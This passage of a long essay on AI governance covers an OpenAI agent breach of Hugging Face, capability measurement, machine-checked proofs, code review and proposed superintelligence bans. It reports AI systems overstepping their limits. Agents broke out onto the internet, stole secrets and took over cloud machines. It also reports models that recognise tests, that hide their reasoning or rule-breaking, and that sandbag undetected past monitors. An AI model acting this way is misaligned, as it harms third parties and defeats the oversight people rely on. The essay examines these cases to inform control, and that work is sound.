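| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recorded action takes place, after Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
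| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the main model involved and its relatives |

The agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days when the alert came on 19 July. OpenAI then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. Detection took up 98 per cent of the total time, so a faster way to stop the tests would have saved little of it. But in those last hours the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of one of the machines in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's earlier repair had also failed quickly, with the agents back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI put the rebuilt server into service.

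Hugging Face reacted faster, and about 58 hours passed between the first theft of secrets and the last recorded action. The company's full reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions, starting on 9 July with the agents' preparations on other companies' computers. Of these, 44 per cent took place on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents went from running commands on a single server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. It is a mistake to assume that an attack like this does harm at a constant rate, because a few hours at one point can matter more than several days at another.

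The human response also only partly explains why the attack ended. Most of the attacking agents had stopped by the early hours of 12 July, before Hugging Face locked out the rest. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process killed the agents that had already stopped, but could not identify it.

Speed explains only part of the failure, because OpenAI and Hugging Face also had lapses that a slower human attacker might have exploited. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July outage did not understand what this meant. At Hugging Face, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody put them together in time.

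Even so, the number of actions made the attack hard to follow. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimated in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that this took hours instead of the usual days. It also changed its alarms so that a serious signal would reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that safeguards have to work as fast as the agents do.

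The damage was small considering how long the agents were at large, mainly because they were looking for ways to pass a test. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. Agents with the same access and more destructive aims could have done far more harm in the same time, and the people responsible would not have noticed any sooner.

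### How quickly AI is changing

Wiener thought that two controllers with very different time scales would have trouble working together, whichever was faster. His example of a process slower than people was science, which develops so slowly that an individual scientist sees only a small part of it. AI research now presents the opposite problem, moving so fast that institutions have trouble keeping up.

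METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of this pace. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model may take more or less time than the person, and it cannot necessarily replace them for two hours.

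When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. More recently it has doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a rate that would increase it eightfold in a year.

The measure is becoming less reliable, because a test cannot measure ability beyond its hardest questions. In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published that month, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Most of the tasks have answers that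 a computer can check, and developers can train models more easily on such tasks. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

The gap may be large in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can complete only much shorter tasks there than the charts suggest. On research tasks at OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is good evidence against treating the horizon as a forecast of what AI will do in a real job, but the data cover only a few months and include little or nothing from Anthropic.

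The evidence from Anthropic points the other way. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the findings of METR, which examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but was very unsure of that figure. It also warned that its index might exaggerate the real improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check. Outsiders cannot examine the case properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

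Both findings can be true, since models may improve quickly on tasks with clear answers while the rest of a researcher's job changes slowly. The apparent pace also depends on which models are counted. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) that the public models alone could be showing a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with the inclusion of models that Anthropic had not released. A government that judges the pace by released models would therefore notice a change later than the companies do.

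Laws take much longer than four months to make. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due to apply later. The original draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. The 39 months between proposal and entry into force are enough for five or six doublings at METR's older rate and nearly ten at the newer one. If a deviation doubled every four months, the simple controller described above could not contain it with a delay of more than about six months. The comparison is loose, because nobody is trying to reduce AI's abilities to zero and a law can be useful without following every improvement. But if a legislature waits to see the effects of one generation of models before writing rules,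 a later generation will probably be in use by the time it writes them.

### Which speed is harder to govern?

Fast operation is easier to control than fast change, because people can prepare for it. Nobody can intervene in an event that lasts a second, but people can test a machine before they use it, limit what it can do and build in automatic stops. Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders before they reach the market, and it penalised Knight for having inadequate ones. Such a rule can last for many years because it concerns orders, prices and amounts of money, which stay much the same however often firms replace their programs.

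This also suggests that a society can cope with rapid change by regulating what a machine can affect instead of how it works. A limit on how much money a program can spend still makes sense when a new version arrives. The approach works less well if each new version can do things that nobody thought to limit. Before May 2026, few people would have written a rule against agents leaving one another messages on a server meant for distributing software.

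Rapid change is therefore harder to govern than rapid action, because it takes away the time people need to prepare for fast machines. Engineers can make an airbag safe because the one in the car works like the one they tested. People who supervise AI models may have to start again with each new version. They do have more time to respond than they would in a market crash, and because a few companies largely set the pace of change, it would be easier to slow if those companies or their governments agreed to. But reaching agreement takes time, and if METR is right about Anthropic, the speed at which AI works is already shortening the time between generations of models.

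## Can people control something they do not understand?

People can often control a new version of a technology without first learning how it works, so rapid change matters less than it otherwise would. They can do this because understanding a technology can mean knowing how it works inside, being able to predict what it will do, or being able to check what it has done.

A person may be able to explain how something works, predict what it will do, or check its results without being able to do all three. The programmers of a chess engine know every line of its code but cannot predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does. Most drivers can predict what a car will do when they brake, though few could explain the hydraulics. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took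 him three years of Sundays, but anyone can check them with one multiplication, without knowing how he found them.

By Ashby and Conant's theorem, a good regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. The model can be a reliable record of what the system does in each situation, even if it doesn't show how the system works inside, as long as the record covers the situations that arise and the system keeps behaving the same way.

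### A drug that worked before anyone could explain it

In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved modafinil, a drug for the sleepiness caused by narcolepsy. In *Intellectual Debt*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain quotes the drug's package leaflet, which lists its mechanism for keeping people awake as "unknown".

The regulator relied on trials instead. In two nine-week studies, researchers randomly gave patients either modafinil or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The researchers then measured how long the patients could stay awake in a quiet, dark room. Those on modafinil stayed awake longer. This was enough to predict the drug's average effect, and a doctor could check whether it helped a particular patient. If it didn't, the patient could stop taking it, and the body would clear most of the last dose within a few days.

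A trial can only reveal effects that occur in the patients it samples, so a trial of several hundred people will probably miss a reaction that affects one patient in 10,000. In 2007, after nine years of sales, the drug's manufacturer added a warning about rare but serious rashes.

Modafinil would have needed trials even if its mechanism had been known. Chemists designed the painkiller Vioxx to block a particular enzyme, so they understood its action much better than anyone understood modafinil's. Merck withdrew it in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

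### Normal accidents

Trials work less well for a large plant, where the danger may come from an unusual combination of small faults. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies have complex interactions, meaning that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little slack in between. Perrow thought nuclear plants had both properties. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, since a problem in one department rarely disrupts the rest. Dams are tightly coupled, but engineers understand fairly well how they fail.

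His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument made it seem that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling while water was escaping through the valve. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. The staff took over two hours to block the leak, and about half of the core melted.

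Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent. He also thought that no organisation could manage both properties well, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate obedience to a drilled procedure.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin challenged this in the 1980s. They studied organisations that should have had many accidents under Perrow's theory but had few, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" seemed to switch between the two styles. On a carrier, senior officers make the decisions most of the time, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing if he sees a danger. Crews rehearse constantly, and officers reward people for reporting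 their own mistakes. In one often-told case, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. The ship sent its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the US nuclear arsenal, which had gone decades without an accidental detonation. He found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota raised the alarm about an intruder, probably a bear, climbing a fence. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed aircraft before an officer stopped them. Sagan concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth, and that a good safety record can owe a great deal to luck.

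Neither theory is easy to test, because researchers have no agreed measure of complexity or coupling. But the Berkeley studies show that practice can make up for a good deal of missing theoretical understanding. Carrier crews know what normal operation looks like because they work for months with equipment that changes slowly. OpenAI's staff had no such experience in July 2026, when their agents' message board was a complex interaction in Perrow's sense. But the coupling was fairly loose, so supervisors can fail to control unfamiliar behaviour even when they have days to think.

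### Intellectual debt

Zittrain (2019) says people take on "intellectual debt" when they accept answers that seem consistently right without trying to find out why they are right. The term is modelled on technical debt, the programmers' name for shortcuts that save time now and cause work later. Accepting unexplained answers can be sensible. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and patients benefited for some seventy years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked.

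Not understanding how things work becomes a bigger problem when people combine them. A pharmacologist who knows how two drugs work can sometimes foresee that they will interact badly. One who knows only that each drug passed its own trials has to test the pair. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, without counting different doses or combinations of three. AI systems that act on one another's output raise the same problem, because each may have passed its tests alone.

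The debt metaphor is imperfect because nobody can calculate the size of the debt, and much of it never has to be repaid. Most users of aspirin never needed Vane's explanation of how it works. An explanation matters most when something behaves strangely and someone has to decide how to respond, as at Three Mile Island. People need explanations less when they can check each answer before using it.

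### Mathematics that a computer can check

Checking works best in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language that breaks an argument into steps small enough for a computer to verify. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, no matter who or what wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, most of them produced by an unreleased AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its manuscript is 199 pages long, but the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard library. A mathematician can therefore find out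 whether the theorem is true by reading those nine lines and running a program that checks the proof.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem, because Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this for the collection, according to Leech and colleagues.

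Lean's approval also does not show that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a piece of school algebra. The claim is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a false proof that used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The wrong factorisation gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. Astra quietly used the correct factors and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only the approval might conclude that the original argument was sound.

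Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. One bound stated in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean proof needs five and so establishes less. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs.

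The results without a complete Lean proof depend on human readers to check them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found a formal proof for only one. Some are also hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who tried to follow a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

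This gap may close quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September 2026 to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Another firm, Axiom Math, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. It found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers. Mathematicians had relied on this proof for years, so even before AI, people depended on arguments that nobody fully understood. Machine checking has made this one more trustworthy.

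Mathematicians want more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if people understood the ideas in AI-written papers, they could use them to do new things, and that otherwise they would have to leave that work to AI as well. Machine checking can thus protect mathematicians from false theorems and still leave them more dependent on the machines that produce the proofs.

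### Code that people no longer read

Programs are harder to check than theorems because hardly anyone can state in a few lines what a program should do. Engineers have proved that a few small, critical programs meet their specifications. In 2009 an Australian team did this for seL4, the core of an operating system, but the proof took some 200,000 lines for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Most companies instead use tests and code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program.

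In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers. The company reached its target in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90 per cent of the changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
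|---|---|---|
| Number of proposed changes | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Number of reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more code in total than before. If all the figures start from the same period, the number of changes that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. People approved about half of all changes without comment, the same share as before.

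The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that engineers later had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Their measures cover only short periods and would miss security flaws or code that is hard to change years later. The company was also unusually well placed to use AI, with no limits on spending and much new software. Its experience suggests that a firm can rely heavily on code it has not read before anything visibly goes wrong. One would expect to see the same thing while an intellectual debt was building up.

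The pattern extends to the projects that build AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no signs of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. For developers who run fleets of agents, it fell below 30 per cent. Only about 50 per cent of these developers' work was reviewed in early 2024, already less than for others, so the fleets explain only part of the gap.

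In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no link between using AI for code review and having less difficulty keeping up. Developers who struggle most may be the quickest to adopt the tools, which could hide a benefit. Some firms have abandoned human review, including the software company StrongDM, which instructs its AI agents that people must not review the code.

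### Models that recognise a test

If people cannot check everything an AI model does, they can try to predict its behaviour from tests, as regulators do with drugs. But even if a model passes all of *n* independent tests, they can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a thousand tests without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent, which is 3,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million tasks daily.

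The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A similar assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software turned on the full pollution controls only when it recognised the conditions of an official emissions test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The deception was discovered because researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads.

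AI models can often tell a test from real use without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts, concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, and that this made safety testing before release less reliable.

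A model may remark that a test scenario looks artificial and still behave as it would otherwise. But in 2025, when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good results in ordinary tests had therefore probably overstated how well it would behave elsewhere. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or, like the researchers who caught Volkswagen, watch what happens in real use.

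### Reading a model's reasoning

Supervisors can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes to itself while working on a problem. An agent that plans to get round a rule may write down the plan before carrying it out. In 2025 several OpenAI researchers and others described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's report on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

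The method became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on a test, the monitors did not detect it. Astra also sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage the researchers had requested. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline appeared across most output lengths.

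OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company therefore thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model that has to work through a hard problem in writing leaves more for a monitor to read. It also stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This is encouraging, but a model can receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder to catch, and both appear to be true of Astra.

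Later designs could make written reasoning much less informative. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so it can do more work before it writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about competitors taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

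### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to find out how models work inside. A model consists of billions of numbers that no programmer chose, and researchers look for patterns among its internal signals that correspond to ideas or steps in a calculation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One set of signals estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the plausible but incorrect answer that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

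Findings about a model's internal patterns can correct or supplement its written reasoning. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on episodes in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview broke rules and hid what it had done. Internal patterns associated with concealment were active at the time, even where the written reasoning left the model's intentions unclear.

The methods are much weaker at ruling things out. In the 2025 work, the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The prompts were short, yet each took hours of expert work, and an agent may take thousands of steps on a single job. Researchers can find a pattern they know how to look for, but finding nothing doesn't prove that the model has no harmful aim, because nobody has a complete list of its patterns. In September 2026 OpenAI was still calling for ways to audit models without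 relying on the chain of thought. Investigators can use interpretability to get evidence about a particular incident, but they cannot yet use it to certify a model as safe.

### When control without understanding works

Doctors could control modafinil without understanding how it worked because four conditions held. The drug behaved the same way from year to year, so earlier trial results still applied. Doctors could easily check whether it was helping. A bad reaction harmed only one patient, who could stop taking the drug. Regulators had years to notice the rare rashes and change the advice.

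Frontier models largely do not meet the condition of stable behaviour. The numbers inside a released model stay fixed until its developer updates it, but its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools, the other agents it interacts with and perhaps whether it detects that it is being tested. A new model replaces it within months.

Some of the work is easy to check. Lean can verify a proof, and ordinary tests can catch many faults in a program. Nobody has a comparable check for strategic advice or the design of an experiment, where a bad answer may take years to show. People have had some time to learn from errors so far, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, but what they learn about one model may not apply to the next.

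Whether the harm is limited depends on what people connect the model to. A model that can only send proofs to a mathematician, who runs them through Lean, can do little damage even if nobody understands it. The same model with internet access could harm people who never chose to use it, particularly if, like Astra, it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. People can limit the harm again by restricting the model's access, even if they understand it no better. But the restrictions also make the model less useful, so the companies that use it have a reason to loosen them.

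## Why not prohibit the technology?

Companies have reasons to loosen any restriction on a useful machine, so some people would rather ban a dangerous technology altogether. With a ban, nobody would have to judge how much access was safe. In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, made a sweeping proposal of this kind in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper.

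In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He didn't expect the machines to be cruel, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that objecting that this was impossible only proved that people were already enslaved.

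A society can keep some control over a technology it cannot give up. A city that needs electricity, for example, can still decide how to generate it and what to charge for it. But as Butler noticed, people can find out how far they depend on a technology by asking whether they could get rid of it.

### The ban in Erewhon

Butler worked the idea out more carefully in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a remote country that has destroyed most of its machines. About five hundred years before the story begins, an Erewhonian scholar wrote a treatise against them. The scholar concedes that people who lost every machine, and all knowledge of how to make more, would die out within six weeks. He also sees that taking a machine away does not restore the world that existed before it. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so withdrawing it suddenly would be like doubling the population without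 providing more food. He therefore wants to destroy only what people can spare, and proposes scrapping everything invented in the previous 300 years.

The Erewhonians banned machines invented within the last 271 years. According to Gillott (2011), in *Death by Mangle*, they chose this number after several years of wrangling over a type of mangle, a machine for pressing laundry, which was just recent enough to be banned. Gillott points out that poor people in Victorian England could earn a living with a mangle and so stay out of the workhouse, and reads the detail as a comment on the Poor Law. It also illustrates a common difficulty with bans. Officials can easily check when a machine was invented, but the date is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, and the washerwomen lost their living to a rule meant for much more advanced machines.

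The ban also led to a civil war that lasted for years and killed half the population. The opponents of machines won, but they fought with every modern weapon they had and invented several more. Afterwards they wrecked the workshops and burned the engineering books. By the time the narrator arrives, only antiquarians are interested in the old machines. Butler put the country behind mountains that hardly anyone crossed, which made the ban easier to keep because the Erewhonians didn't have to compete with people who had kept their machines.

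Another Erewhonian writer opposed the ban on the grounds that machines are parts of the human body. A spade, for example, in effect lengthens the forearm of the man digging with it. Unlike other animals, people can leave many of their limbs lying about and pick them up when needed. Destroying machines would therefore maim their owners. The writer worried instead that machines would make life so easy that the human body would degenerate.

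The argument compares a technology to a limb, so it is strongest for tools that are easy to control, such as a spade, which does nothing until someone lifts it. It is much weaker for an AI agent, which, unlike a limb, can work out its own steps and leave messages for other agents.

Butler did not mean this as a programme. In the preface to the second edition he denied that he was making fun of Darwin, whom he admired, and called the machine chapters an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". His target was another book, which he declined to name, and Gillott finds the targets of the satire hard to identify in general. The scholar's point about steam power concerns only how many people a country can feed, so it doesn't depend on the analogy between machines and living species, which may well be specious.

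### Von Neumann's case against prohibition

The mathematician John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), called banning particular technologies a "pseudosolution". He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and he was worried about nuclear weapons and weather control, which he expected within a few decades. He thought the same knowledge would serve both good and bad purposes, so anyone who understood the climate well enough to prevent a drought could also cause one.

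He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate "the lions from the lambs". Governments had tried to keep secret military science apart from open science, but the separation lasted perhaps five years. Secrecy can be useful even if it lasts only a few years, but a ban has to last longer. He thought that people could suppress the dangerous techniques in the long run only by stopping all technological progress.

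Breaking a ban would bring a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. Von Neumann argued that an authority strong enough to do this could exist only if nations had already settled the conflicts that made the ban seem necessary. He also thought an industrial civilisation would accept such restraint only after the disasters it feared had happened.

He would have preferred to abolish war, but doubted that people would manage it. That left "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day to day with patience, flexibility and intelligence. His own forecasts support this approach. He thought energy might be free within a few decades and that governments would soon be able to alter the climate at will. A ban designed in 1955 around those forecasts would have mostly targeted technologies that never arrived.

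The weak point of his alternative is that it relies on people correcting their mistakes. The delivery company that gave up its dispatchers and maps also made a series of small decisions, each sensible at the time. Small decisions are safer only if people find out which ones were wrong while they can still reverse them, which is what Collingridge advised.

Controlling a scarce material or machine is sometimes enough to enforce a ban, although von Neumann also assumed that a ban has to suppress knowledge. The physics of the atomic bomb has been public for decades, but a country still needs enriched uranium or plutonium to build one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 has 191 parties and has probably limited the number of nuclear states, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. Current proposals to ban superintelligence rely on a similar bottleneck in the supply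 of chips.

### What people now propose to ban

Superintelligence means AI that is substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds it with methods like today's, everyone will die. They want an international agreement prohibiting its development. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of 2024's most advanced AI chips without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful AI methods should be illegal. Their target is AI more capable than today's, so people could keep using today's chatbots.

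In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a much shorter proposal. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* proposes banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. The ban would not cover AI short of superintelligence, and the organisers speak warmly of AI tools. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. People who disagree about so much could sign the same text partly because it does not specify where superintelligence begins, who would judge whether the conditions had been met or how the ban would be enforced. Because of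 these gaps, an AI company could also endorse the whole text and continue training new models.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) try to fill these gaps with a draft treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

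| Activity | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training one with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Training one with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Keeping chips together with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
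| Research towards more capable general AI | Restricted |
| Using current AI, or developing narrow systems such as self-driving cars | Allowed |

Some existing models were trained with more computation than the upper limit would allow. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using it, but nobody could train a new model on that scale. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses, and other proposals differ widely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses one that would set the absolute limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and let a joint international laboratory work below it.

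The treaty's most controversial part is the restriction on research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They include it because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After five more years of progress at the same rate, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in three days. A limit on chips would then be useless unless inspectors monitored ordinary computers too.

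This is a modern form of von Neumann's argument, and the treaty's drafters accept part of his conclusion. They would stop much of the progress in AI, but not all technological progress. They hope to do little damage to other fields, and they think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would still be hard to separate dangerous research from harmless research, since an engineer who finds a better way to train self-driving cars may have found a better way to train other AI systems too.

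Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty has drawbacks. People would forgo benefits from better AI, perhaps for decades, and governments could abuse the powers they would need to track chips and researchers. They consider the treaty worthwhile because many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent, far above the risk society tolerates from nuclear power. Someone who put the chance at one in a million could accept all their reasoning about chips and still reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments are not yet willing to sign it. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. The treaty therefore has to cover every country, and making a reluctant country comply could require force.

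### Three earlier bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam all over the world when two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production, and they soon agreed to deeper cuts. Rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

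People gave up CFCs because substitutes let them keep their refrigerators. A handful of large companies made the chemicals, and several of them could sell the substitutes. Governments allowed exceptions where no substitute was ready, so asthma patients kept their CFC inhalers for years after the general deadline. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and treaty members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Cheating can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted. Some of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

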